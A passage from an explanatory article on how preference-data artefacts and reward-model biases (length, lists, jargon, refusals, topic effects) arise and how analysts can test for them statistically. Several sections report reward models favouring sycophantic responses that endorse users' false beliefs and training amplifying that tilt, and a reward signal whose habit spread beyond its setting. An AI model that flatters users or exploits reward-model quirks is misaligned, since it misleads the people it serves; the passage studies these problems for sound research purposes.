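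The effects in HH-RLHF are only suggestive. Responses that mention children might win because they warn of a danger to them or give useful advice to parents. Responses that mention robots might lose because the model is talking about itself instead of helping. Nobody has tested these explanations.

The Reddit effects may reflect the subjects of the forums. For example, mentioning costs might be useful on a forum about cars but irrelevant on one about history. Movva and colleagues used at most 1,000 examples from each forum to prevent a few from dominating the features, but the estimated effects are still averages over all the forums.

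Patterns can also differ between parts of a single dataset. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) looked for shortcuts in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for testing reward models, and analysed its six subsets separately. A language model saw examples without their labels and proposed superficial patterns, each written as a short program that checks a text for the pattern. One program checks whether a response has more than three bullet points. The researchers kept the patterns that predicted the labels in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

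| Subset | Significant patterns | Example | Associated with being | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic language | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | 4 | An offer to help solve the problem "step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headings | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | 195 | Names of Harry Potter houses | Chosen | 3.6 |
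| Precise instruction following | 0 | None | — | — |

An odds ratio of 3.6 means the odds of being chosen were 3.6 times as high for responses with the pattern as for those without it. For patterns associated with rejection, the ratio compares the odds of being rejected.

Formatting and refusals are associated with being chosen in some data and with being rejected in other data. In the Factuality subset, section headings predict that a response was chosen, while in Focus, bullet points and bold text predict that it was rejected. Apologetic refusals are strongly associated with being chosen in the Safety subset, but refusals were the most heavily penalised feature on LMArena. The benchmark's creators may have intended refusals to be the right answers to dangerous requests, in which case the association in Safety isn't an error in the labels.

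The Harry Potter pattern is the clearest example of a feature that depends on a topic. About 53% of responses that named a house were chosen. Together with the odds ratio, this implies that about 24% of the other responses in the subset were chosen. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the pattern to "topic-specific annotation noise rather than a systematic reward-model bias".

They are right to distinguish a pattern in the labels from a bias in a model, and they didn't test a reward model on these data. But they call the pattern noise, which suggests that some labels were wrong, and they don't show that any were. The Ties subset consists of questions with several acceptable answers. If one asks for the name of a house at Hogwarts, the school in the books, responses that name a house should win. The labels would then be correct, and the pattern would be a topic-specific artefact.

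The method would probably miss the sustainability penalty. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that a short program can't detect a feature that depends on the meaning of a text, such as its topic or style. A program can easily find the word "Gryffindor", but a response can stress sustainability in many different words.

### An earlier example from language inference

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) described similar problems in other language datasets before reward models became common. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For the main datasets, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote a hypothesis for each of these three labels.

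A worker can easily write a contradiction by adding a negative word, such as by changing the premise "The man is sleeping" to "The man is not sleeping". Negative words then become a clue to the label, which a model can use without understanding how the two sentences are related. In MNLI, a large dataset of such sentence pairs, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the word "never" had an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction.

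Negatively correlated sampling may have created an artefact in a similar way. The crowdworkers had to write sentences that fitted a label, and Llama had to write responses with diverse values. In both cases, an easy way to follow the instruction left a pattern in the text that had little to do with what the dataset's creators wanted to measure.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested whether models used the patterns in MNLI. They removed a pattern from examples without changing the correct label, then checked whether the model's prediction changed. Of the ten patterns, nine affected BERT, but only six affected RoBERTa, a similar model. One pattern, which combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had an odds ratio of 10 but no significant effect on either model. That test used only 27 examples, so it could have missed a small effect.

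## Do reward models learn these artefacts?

A model doesn't always learn a pattern in its labels, as the tests on MNLI showed. A reward model can learn an artefact that researchers plant, such as the preference for lists described earlier. In ordinary datasets, nobody knows beforehand which patterns are artefacts, so researchers have to infer what a model learned from the data by looking at its behaviour.

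### What does a reward model memorise?

A reward model can fit a training pair by applying a rule that it has learned from many other pairs, or by memorising that particular pair. To tell the two apart, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. Its *counterfactual memorisation* is

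$$\text{memorisation}=\bar p_{\text{in}}-\bar p_{\text{out}},$$

where $\bar p_{\text{in}}$ is the average probability that the annotator's choice received from the 20 models trained on the pair, and $\bar p_{\text{out}}$ is the average from the five models that had not seen it. The researchers did this for 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English-language part of Community Alignment. They held out all of an annotator's pairs together, so a model could not learn that person's tastes from the remaining ones.

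The difference means little without the two probabilities behind it, as these invented examples show.

| Pair in training | Pair held out | Memorisation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | A rule learned from other pairs already predicts the choice |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | The choice goes against such a rule, and the model has learned it as an exception |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | The model has neither a rule that covers the pair nor a memory of it |

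The second row is the most useful for finding artefacts. If models get a choice badly wrong unless they were trained on it, they have probably learned a rule that favours the other response, and they will apply that rule to new responses.

Most pairs in both datasets resembled the first row. To find out how the others differed, Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by 84 features of the responses, such as length, politeness and refusals, and added the datasets' information about the annotators and language models. They trained a small neural network to predict memorisation from all of this, then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to estimate each feature's contribution. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment.

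On PRISM, the reward models behaved as if they had learned a rule favouring longer responses. They did well on unseen pairs in which the annotator had chosen the longer or more complex response, but they had to memorise choices of the shorter one. The most heavily memorised pairs typically had a brief chosen answer, sometimes a single word. The rule seems to depend on the dataset. On PRISM, the more distinct words the chosen response had compared with the rejected one, the less this feature contributed to memorisation (a correlation of −0.95). On Community Alignment, the correlation was close to zero (0.07).

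Compliance followed a similar pattern. The models readily predicted that annotators would choose a response that complied with the user's request, but had to memorise cases where someone chose a refusal. A rule favouring compliance fits PRISM well, since people there strongly preferred informative answers to refusals, but it would be a poor guide to dangerous requests. The study found no such rule favouring flattery. Unseen pairs were harder to predict when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question.

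On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which of the 21 language models had written each response. Reward models don't receive this information, but they can pick up differences in style. The reward models' average scores ranked the 21 models much as the annotators' ratings did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. When an annotator chose a response from an unpopular model over one from a more popular model, reward models trained on that pair did somewhat worse than usual, and those not trained on it did much worse.

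This is only partly a dataset artefact, though Verhoeven and colleagues treat it as one. If the popular models write better answers, their style is reasonable evidence of quality, and a reward model that relies on it will usually be right. Relying on style fails when a popular model answers badly, or when a language model in training learns the style without the quality, which is likely if the style alone raises the score.

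In Community Alignment, the reward models did poorly on the choices of annotators with at most a secondary education, especially annotators who were not in the training data. This group made up about 14% of the annotators and supplied 22% of the pairs. Their English and topics didn't differ from those of the other annotators, but almost all of them came from a second recruitment wave aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorise this trait through the annotators' prompts and choices.

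Two other explanations fit equally well. These annotators may have chosen more haphazardly than the rest, or they may have had stable tastes that differed from the majority's. In either case, no general rule would predict their labels, and a model could fit them only by memorising them. Both explanations are also consistent with the models doing worse on this group even for pairs they had trained on. A developer would want to treat random noise very differently from a genuine preference particular to this group.

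The researchers claim that reward models memorise the wrong pairs. PRISM participants rated responses out of 100, so the gap between two ratings shows how strong a preference was. The models gave high probabilities to pairs with a wide gap when those pairs were in the training data, but the gap made little difference on held-out pairs unless it was extreme. The researchers argue that an ideal reward model would do the opposite, predicting obvious choices from general rules and memorising only close ones.

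The design of the study may account for some of this result. On PRISM, the training loss included the gap between the ratings, so training treated strong preferences differently from weak ones. Community Alignment has no ratings, so the researchers estimated the strength of a preference from how many people chose each response when several people saw the same prompt. But a reward model gives the same text the same score regardless of who the annotator was. If five people prefer one response and five prefer the other, the average probability the model assigns to their choices cannot exceed 50%, however much it memorises. Pairs on which people agree will therefore look better memorised than disputed ones.

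The experiment also has more general limits. The reward model had only 1 billion parameters, though a smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results. Five models are few for estimating a held-out probability. The researchers trained for three passes through the data, although performance on unseen pairs was best after one and extra passes encourage memorisation. They also observed features instead of changing them, so the contributions are associations.

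The main difficulty with topic-specific artefacts is that the held-out pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs. A rule that marks down sustainability everywhere would correctly predict most unseen choices in Community Alignment, where the theme usually loses, so it would look like successful generalisation and produce a *low* memorisation score. The method can therefore reveal shortcuts that sometimes fail within a dataset, but not an artefact that holds throughout it. The researchers did find sustainability again among the features they extracted from Community Alignment with a sparse autoencoder, but they didn't test how a reward model scores the theme on prompts where it is relevant.

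### Do reward models exaggerate patterns in the data?

An analyst can also look for a learned preference by changing one feature of a response and comparing the scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* does this for five features, with 100 questions each. A language model produced two versions of each answer, one with more of the feature, and three people said which they preferred. The study tested four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. On average, the models scored the version with more of the feature higher in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%.

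These averages hide large differences between the features. The last column of the table is derived from the paper's agreement rates, which leave out ties and three-way splits.

| Exaggerated feature | Reward models scored it higher | Human majority preferred it | Pairs on which the three people were unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | About as often | 42% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | 57% |
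| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 32% |
| Agreement with the user | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 22% |

The reward models' strongest preference was for lists, which was also the preference people shared most closely, disagreeing with the models on only about 15% of pairs. The models chose the plain version over the one with jargon slightly more than half the time, but people chose it far more consistently. Models and people disagreed on more than 50% of pairs for both jargon and vagueness. Flattery was more of a problem for three commercial chatbots that the study used as judges, which preferred the more agreeable version in roughly 75–85% of cases.

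Part of the disagreement comes from the human verdicts. Three annotators choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous 25% of the time, and less often if they could also choose "tie". On length and flattery, the annotators were unanimous no more often than that, so a second panel might well have reversed many of the majority verdicts. The verdicts on vagueness were much more consistent, but those annotators were three of the study's own researchers.

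*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also argues that training amplifies weak patterns in the data. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people in the experiment and +0.36 for a strong reward model. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, the labels leaned towards some of the features. When only one response was a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%.

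The results show that reward models often respond to an isolated feature in ways that people don't. They are weaker evidence of amplification, because the study counts which version scored higher and ignores by how much. Suppose that jargon wins exactly 54.4% of comparisons between otherwise equal responses. A perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry model would then score the jargon version higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.544}{0.456}\approx 0.18$$

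in every such pair. Its predicted win rate would be exactly right, yet it would prefer jargon 100% of the time by the study's measure. A slight lean in the labels can thus look like a strong preference in the model even if the model has exaggerated nothing. The correlation of +0.36 has the same weakness, since it also uses only the winner.

The human baseline also changed, with jargon winning slightly more than half of its comparisons in the training data but only about a fifth in the experiment. The paper suggests that people notice a feature more when little else differs between the responses. Jargon may also have accompanied better answers in the training data, in which case the labels did not reflect a preference for jargon and the reward models learned an unintended correlation.

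Showing that the imbalance in Skywork caused the models' preferences would require removing it and retraining the models. The study instead fine-tuned them on extra pairs that penalised each feature. This weakened the preferences, but it could have done so whatever their cause.

### How does policy training magnify a small tilt?

Even a reward model that reproduces the labels perfectly can lead to a language model with a much stronger habit than any annotator had. Shapira and colleagues show how this happens with responses that endorse a user's false belief. In the idealised theory of reinforcement learning described earlier, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps the language model close to its original version. If the original model endorses the belief in a share $p$ of its responses to some prompt, the share after training, $p'$, satisfies

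$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\lambda}\text{ over endorsing responses}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\lambda}\text{ over correcting responses}},$$

where $r$ is a response's score.

Suppose annotators choose the endorsing response in 55% of comparisons, so that endorsing responses score 0.2 higher than correcting ones. The original model endorses the belief 20% of the time, or at odds of 0.25. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, training multiplies these odds by $e^{2}$, or 7.4, and the share of endorsing responses rises to 65%. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, the multiplier is $e^{4}$, or 55, and the share rises to 93%. The reward model has made no error in either case. The share rises this much because the small score advantage applies to every endorsing response. A model that never endorsed the belief would be unaffected, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero.

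The result holds for any feature, including one that loses for an accidental reason. In Community Alignment, responses that stressed sustainability won about 33% of their comparisons after adjusting for length, which corresponds to a score penalty of about 0.7. Suppose a reward model applied that penalty to every prompt, and a language model mentioned sustainability in half of its answers to people who wanted eco-friendly options. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of a mention by $e^{-7}$, and fewer than one answer in a thousand would still mention sustainability. Nobody has shown that a reward model trained on these data does this, and real training never matches the calculation exactly, but the calculation shows why a moderate penalty could matter if it were applied to the wrong prompts.

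Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt in the scores to the labels, using the average log-odds from the earlier example of the ten flattering replies. They call this average the mixed-pair bias statistic, $B(x)$ for a prompt $x$, because it covers only comparisons between an endorsing response and a correcting one. Comparisons between two endorsing responses don't directly show which group people prefer. If $B(x)$ is positive, light training makes the language model more sycophantic on that prompt.

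Heavier training can have the opposite effect. Suppose all endorsing responses score 1, while 99% of correcting responses score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Endorsing responses have the higher average score, 1 against 0.05. With $\lambda$ at 1, the two averages in the formula are 2.7 and 2.5, so endorsement becomes slightly more common. With heavier training, at $\lambda = 0.5$, they are 7.4 and 221, and endorsement almost disappears because the few high-scoring corrections now get so much weight. An analyst therefore can't tell from an average preference alone which way strong optimisation will push a model.

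The statistic is also less reliable when people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which $B(x)$ is 0.32 but the fitted reward model scores endorsing responses 0.07 lower on average. They prove that if $B(x)$ is large enough and the model's errors on these comparisons are small, the model still scores endorsing responses higher on average.

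To see how common such tilts are, the researchers took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them. The correcting responses had the higher average score on most prompts, but the endorsing responses did on roughly 30–40%.

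They next had a language model generate several ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured endorsement, and less sycophantic on the rest. This was a fair test of the prediction because the researchers had measured the tilt on responses from a different language model. The experiment shows the effect of a tilt, but not which labels, if any, produced it, because it started from reward models that were already trained.

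Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a reward model will be more sycophantic if the people who wrote the prompts also labelled the responses, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer answers that share it. PRISM and LMArena both collect labels this way. If they are right, a developer could mistake an effect of the collection method for a general human preference for flattery.

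### How did a reward for one setting spread?

Language models, like reward models, can generalise too widely, even when developers apply a reward only where they intend to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

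The mentions were concentrated in one optional setting, a "Nerdy" personality whose instructions called for playful language. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions explained some of this. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher.

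That signal applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, if a word goes from 1% to 3% of responses in one setting, a similar proportional increase might take it from 0.01% to 0.03% in another. The increase is easy to miss there because the word is still rare.

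Reusing model outputs as training data probably spread the habit further. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain goblins, and those outputs become examples for later supervised training. The company found many goblins and gremlins in such data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress the habit.

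OpenAI doesn't blame human annotators or say whether the reward signal came from preference pairs, so the case is not evidence that an accident in human labels became a bias. The evidence for spreading is circumstantial, because it comes from trends during training, not from a comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward. Still, the parallel rise is hard to explain if the effect stayed within the setting. It suggests that a reward model that penalises sustainability only where the theme is irrelevant might not be safe either, because the language model could learn to avoid the theme everywhere.

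### Which biases come from the pretrained model?

A reward model may also have a bias that the preference data did not create. Developers build most reward models from a pretrained language model, which already has tendencies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*) studied ten leading reward models, each built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

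Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that one Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The larger analysis used a validated list of words about agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "friends" and "relationships"). Across 27 wordings of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the *worst* thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

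The difference exists before any reward modelling. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that a small Llama model and a small Gemma model gave to the same words as answers, and found the same split in both the pretrained and the instruction-following versions. They then compared instruction-following models of many sizes from the two families, and in all 21 combinations Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love". They also trained their own reward models from both families, varying the source and amount of preference data between runs but keeping data and settings identical across families. The difference appeared again and was surprisingly durable.

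One-word answers to abstract questions make inherited tendencies easier to detect, because ordinary preference pairs contain little that could override those tendencies. The study also compares the two families only with each other, not with a human standard, so neither leaning is necessarily a mistake. It doesn't show that pretraining causes a preference for length, lists or jargon. There is some reason to suspect this for length, because that preference appeared even in Wu's experiment with random labels.

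Pretraining may matter most where the preference data do not clearly favour one rule over another. In the earlier example, the labels barely distinguished a rule against all advice to see a doctor from a rule against irrelevant advice. A reward model's choice between them could then depend on the language model it started from, so the same artefact might bias one reward model and not another. Existing studies provide little evidence on this. Verhoeven and colleagues used only Llama models, while *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested two models from each of two families but averaged its main results over all four.

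## Which checks on the data separate an artefact from a general preference?

A reward model can learn an artefact, so it helps to find artefacts before training. An analyst can first test whether an apparent preference could be due to chance, then check whether it holds across topics, annotators and datasets. Most of these checks need only the existing labels, but if the data contain too few relevant prompts, someone has to collect more.

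### Could the pattern be due to chance?

Movva and colleagues tested 31 named features in Community Alignment. If none of them were related to the labels, tests at the 5% level would still produce about 31 × 0.05 ≈ 1.6 false findings on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.95³¹, or about 80%. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance at or below 5% by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value below 0.0016. Of the 31 features, 29 passed, so chance is a poor explanation for most of them, provided that the p-values are sound.

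Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/31, the next with 0.05/30 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used it in a reanalysis of 29,347 rated responses from PRISM. Participants who considered helpfulness more important than other qualities seemed to give more weight to a response's relevance to the prompt (p = 0.02). But this was one of seven similar tests, and the corrected p-value was 0.15. A similar test using participants' absolute ratings of helpfulness's importance remained significant after correction (corrected p = 0.025).

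These corrections work only if the analyst counts every test. Movva and colleagues' features don't depend on the labels, so the number of tests is known. An analyst who browses the labels for patterns and then tests the most striking one has in effect made many comparisons, and needs to test that pattern on new pairs.

A feature that passes a strict threshold may still have a much smaller effect than estimated. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that selecting significant results exaggerates their average size, and that stricter thresholds exaggerate it more. For example, if a feature's true effect is 3 percentage points and the standard error is 2 points, an estimate must exceed 3.9 points to pass at the 5% level, and those that pass average 5.2. With the Bonferroni threshold for 31 tests, an estimate must exceed 6.3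 points, and those that pass average 7.1.

The exaggeration is worst when a study has low power, meaning a small chance of detecting the effect. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a simulation by Andrew Gelman and John Carlin in which the power was 6%. The significant estimates were on average 9.7 times the true effect, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

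In preference data, selecting effects that pass a threshold mostly exaggerates the effects of rare features. In PRISM, for example, responses without substantive information on Israel–Palestine had an estimated effect of −18 points, but only 2% of pairs differed in this way. Zhang and colleagues count 27,172 comparisons in PRISM, so the estimate comes from at most about 540 pairs and has a standard error of at least 4 points. To pass Movva and colleagues' threshold, the estimate had to be at least about 13 points in size. If the true effect were −8 points, they could have detected it only by overestimating its size.

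One remedy is to select features using half of the data and estimate their effects using the other half. Another is to shrink each estimate towards zero. If the true effects of all features follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, the best estimate is

$$b^{*}=b\times\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2},$$

where $b$ is the original estimate and $s$ its standard error. With $\tau$ at 10 points and $s$ at 4.3, an effect of −18 shrinks to about −15. With $s$ at 1 point, it hardly changes.

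### How many independent judgements are there?

An ordinary logistic regression treats every pair as a separate piece of evidence. But one annotator's choices tend to resemble each other, so a hundred choices by one person reveal less about people in general than one choice each by a hundred people. The design effect is the factor by which this dependence multiplies the variance of an estimate. If each annotator makes $m$ comparisons and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, then

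$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho.$$

Annotators in Community Alignment held a median of 26 conversations and made a median of 67 comparisons. With 67 comparisons per annotator and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 7.6, so 7,600 comparisons carry as much information as 1,000 independent ones. With only one comparison from each conversation, the design effect would be 3.5, and 3,500 comparisons would carry that much information.

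For a particular feature, $m$ counts only the comparisons in which the two responses differ in that feature. Length differs in nearly every pair, so its $m$ is about 67, while a feature that differs in one pair in ten has an $m$ of about 7. The table applies the formula to five datasets, again with an assumed correlation of 0.1. The figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, and the others from Zhang and colleagues' description of Community Alignment.

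| Dataset | Comparisons or labelled examples per annotator | Design effect if the feature differs in every pair | Design effect if it differs in one pair in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 19 (median) | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Community Alignment | 67 (median) | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 75 (mean) | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| MultiPref | 225 (mean) | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,473 (mean) | 148 | 15.6 |

Only 115 people supplied the 169,352 comparisons in HH-RLHF. At this correlation, the whole dataset would measure a preference for length about as precisely as 1,100 independent comparisons. The public release doesn't identify the annotators, so outside analysts can't measure the real correlation or correct for it.

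The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect. A design effect of 7.6 makes it 2.8 times as large, so a result that appeared to be four standard errors from zero is only about 1.5 away. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found adjustments of this size in tests of language models, where several questions often concern the same passage. The corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on one reading test, but only 1.10 times on another, so analysts need to measure the dependence in each dataset.

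Comparisons on the same prompt are also related. In Community Alignment, choosing one response out of four creates three pairs with the same winner. The 137,000 pairs in the English subset that Verhoeven and colleagues used come from only about 45,800 choices. If someone chose a response for its accuracy, every other feature that set it apart from the three rejected responses also gets three wins.

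The usual remedy is to resample whole annotators. The analyst draws annotators at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original dataset, adding all of an annotator's comparisons to the new sample each time that person is drawn. The analyst then estimates the effect again, and repeats both steps perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the effect might vary with a different set of people. Resampling whole prompts in the same way shows how much it depends on the questions. In a simulation in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025), only confidence intervals that allowed for such groups contained the true value 95% of the time.

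Resampling makes the uncertainty more realistic, but it can't remove an artefact. If every annotator favours answers with more citations, so will every resample.

### Does the result depend on a few comparisons?

A result can pass these tests and still depend on very few labels. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes from LMArena changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another. On MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and 80 carefully designed questions, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader.

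Trying every possible set of votes would take too long, so the researchers estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, remove the votes that contribute most, and fit the Bradley–Terry model again. The final fit is exact, so any reversal they find is real, but they can miss others because the contributions are only estimates. Both decisive votes on LMArena were losses by the second-placed model to much weaker ones, ranked 43rd and 45th.

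This fragility partly reflects how close the top two models were. Strong preferences about a feature are much harder to overturn. If a feature loses 67 of 100 comparisons, an analyst would have to remove 34 of those losses to bring it level, compared with only 2 if it loses 51.

Rare features are again the most vulnerable. For the Israel–Palestine feature in PRISM, removing about 30 well-chosen pairs, or 0.1% of the dataset, would make the effect non-significant. An analyst can read those 30 pairs to see whether they share a topic, an annotator or an obvious mistake. It would be wrong to delete them only because they are influential, since an unusual choice may be sincere.

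### Does the preference hold on different topics?

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a topic that makes all answers look bad can't by itself create a preference for one of them. The remaining danger is that people like a feature on some topics and dislike it on others. To look for this, an analyst can add an interaction between feature and topic to the regression:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a\text{ beats }b)}{\Pr(b\text{ beats }a)}=\alpha+\beta z+\sum_t \delta_t T_t z+\gamma\ell.$$

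As before, $z$ is the difference in the feature between the responses, and $\ell$ is their difference in length. $T_t$ is 1 if the prompt is about topic $t$ and 0 otherwise. One topic is the baseline and has no term of its own. The feature's effect is $\beta$ on the baseline topic and $\beta+\delta_t$ on topic $t$.

In the earlier example, advice to see a doctor wins 20% of comparisons on most prompts and 70% on prompts about worrying symptoms. If we ignore length and set $z=1$ for the response with the advice, $\beta$ is −1.39 and $\delta$ for symptoms is +2.23. Their sum is +0.85, so the preference reverses on prompts about symptoms.

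Chen and colleagues ran a similar regression on PRISM, comparing only ratings that the same person gave to responses to the same prompt. Responses that were one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher out of 100, and this advantage was 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial subjects. The penalty for refusals and disclaimers was 2.14 points overall, but 1.18 points smaller in those conversations. Longer responses had an advantage in every type of conversation, but the size of both effects depended on the type.

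Detecting an interaction takes a lot of data. If a feature appears in 900 comparisons on ordinary prompts and 100 on prompts where it is relevant, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of about 5 points, nearly all of it from the smaller group. A non-significant interaction may therefore reflect too few relevant prompts. Multiple testing also becomes a bigger problem, because 31 features and 20 topics produce 620 tests and about 31 false findings at the 5% level.

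A simpler check is to leave out each topic in turn and re-estimate the overall effect. Suppose a feature appears in 200 comparisons about tax, where it wins 30%, and in 50 about recipes and 50 about travel, where it wins half.

| Topic left out | Win rate on the remaining topics |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Recipes | 34% |
| Travel | 34% |
| Tax | 50% |

The apparent dislike of sustainability disappears only when the tax prompts are left out, so it comes from them. Leaving out one topic at a time is less helpful when several topics share the same artefact, because the artefact remains in the others. For example, if sustainability is irrelevant to nearly all the prompts in a dataset, the apparent dislike will remain whichever topic is left out. Grouping the prompts by relevance instead of by topic avoids this problem.

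Analysts can leave out other groups in the same way. Chen and colleagues removed each of PRISM's 21 language models in turn to check that no single model was responsible for one of their main results.

These checks don't work if the feature occurs on only one topic. The names of Harry Potter houses, for example, rarely come up outside questions about the books. The data then determine only the sum $\beta+\delta_t$, not how much of the effect is general and how much is specific to the topic. Leaving that topic out removes every comparison that involves the feature. A program may still give an estimate for other topics, especially if it imposes some structure on the estimates, but that estimate comes from the model's assumptions. The analyst can conclude only that the preference holds on the one topic.

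### Do different annotators share the preference?

An average preference can come from nearly everyone or from a large minority with strong tastes. A random-slopes model estimates how much people differ by giving each annotator $i$ a separate coefficient $\beta_i$ for the feature and assuming that these coefficients follow a normal distribution:

$$\beta_i\sim N(\bar\beta,\tau^2).$$

In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimated that using prose instead of lists had an average effect $\bar\beta$ of −0.37, with a spread between annotators $\tau$ of 0.42. Zero is 0.88 standard deviations above that average, so they estimated that 18% of annotators prefer prose. No other feature had a spread above 0.22.

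Fitting a separate regression for each person and counting the positive coefficients would exaggerate how much people differ, because random error adds to the spread of the estimates. If each coefficient had a standard error of 0.3, the estimates would have a spread of $\sqrt{0.42^2+0.3^2}=0.52$, and about 24% would be positive. Movva and colleagues' model separates this error from real differences. When they divided the annotators into two random halves, the features with the most disagreement in one half tended to have the most in the other (rank correlation 0.77). The 18% still depends on assuming a normal distribution, which would poorly describe two distinct groups.

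The preference for lists also varied with education, gender and age. But Verhoeven and colleagues found that education coincides with a recruitment wave in Community Alignment, so an apparent difference between educational groups could reflect how each group was recruited or instructed.

To check that differences between people didn't come merely from their prompts, Chen and colleagues let the effect of length in PRISM vary between participants and between conversations. The average effect of length was 0.23, and the spread between participants was 0.17 on the same scale. The spread stayed at 0.17 when the researchers controlled for conversation type and prompt length, so people's tastes seem to differ beyond what these two factors explain.

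With a median of six conversations per participant, the data reveal little about each person's preferences. Estimates of the same person's preferences from two halves of their conversations correlated at only 0.02. A developer who removed annotators based on these estimates would be choosing them almost at random.

A random-slopes model also can't distinguish a sincere taste from a habit, but other evidence from the same people can help. Participants in PRISM who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight when rating other conversations, even later ones, which suggests that some of the variation reflects what people actually want. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers' rules for detecting such requests missed most of them.

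Another check is to estimate a preference from some annotators and test how well it predicts the choices of others. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, ran this kind of check on three datasets of language-understanding questions. On OpenBookQA, one of the three, model accuracy was up to 23 percentage points lower on questions written by annotators absent from the training data than on a random sample of questions of the same size.

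The held-out annotators' questions might simply have been harder. To test this, the researchers moved 10–30% of a held-out annotator's questions into the training data. Accuracy on the rest quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and one other dataset, so the model had been missing something specific to the annotator. On the third dataset, MNLI, accuracy barely changed. Annotators wrote the questions in these datasets, which gave a model more personal style to learn than a choice between two responses does. Splitting by annotator is still useful for preference data, and Verhoeven and colleagues did so in their study of memorisation. It can reveal a habit peculiar to a few people, but not one that the held-out annotators share.

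### Does the preference appear in other datasets?

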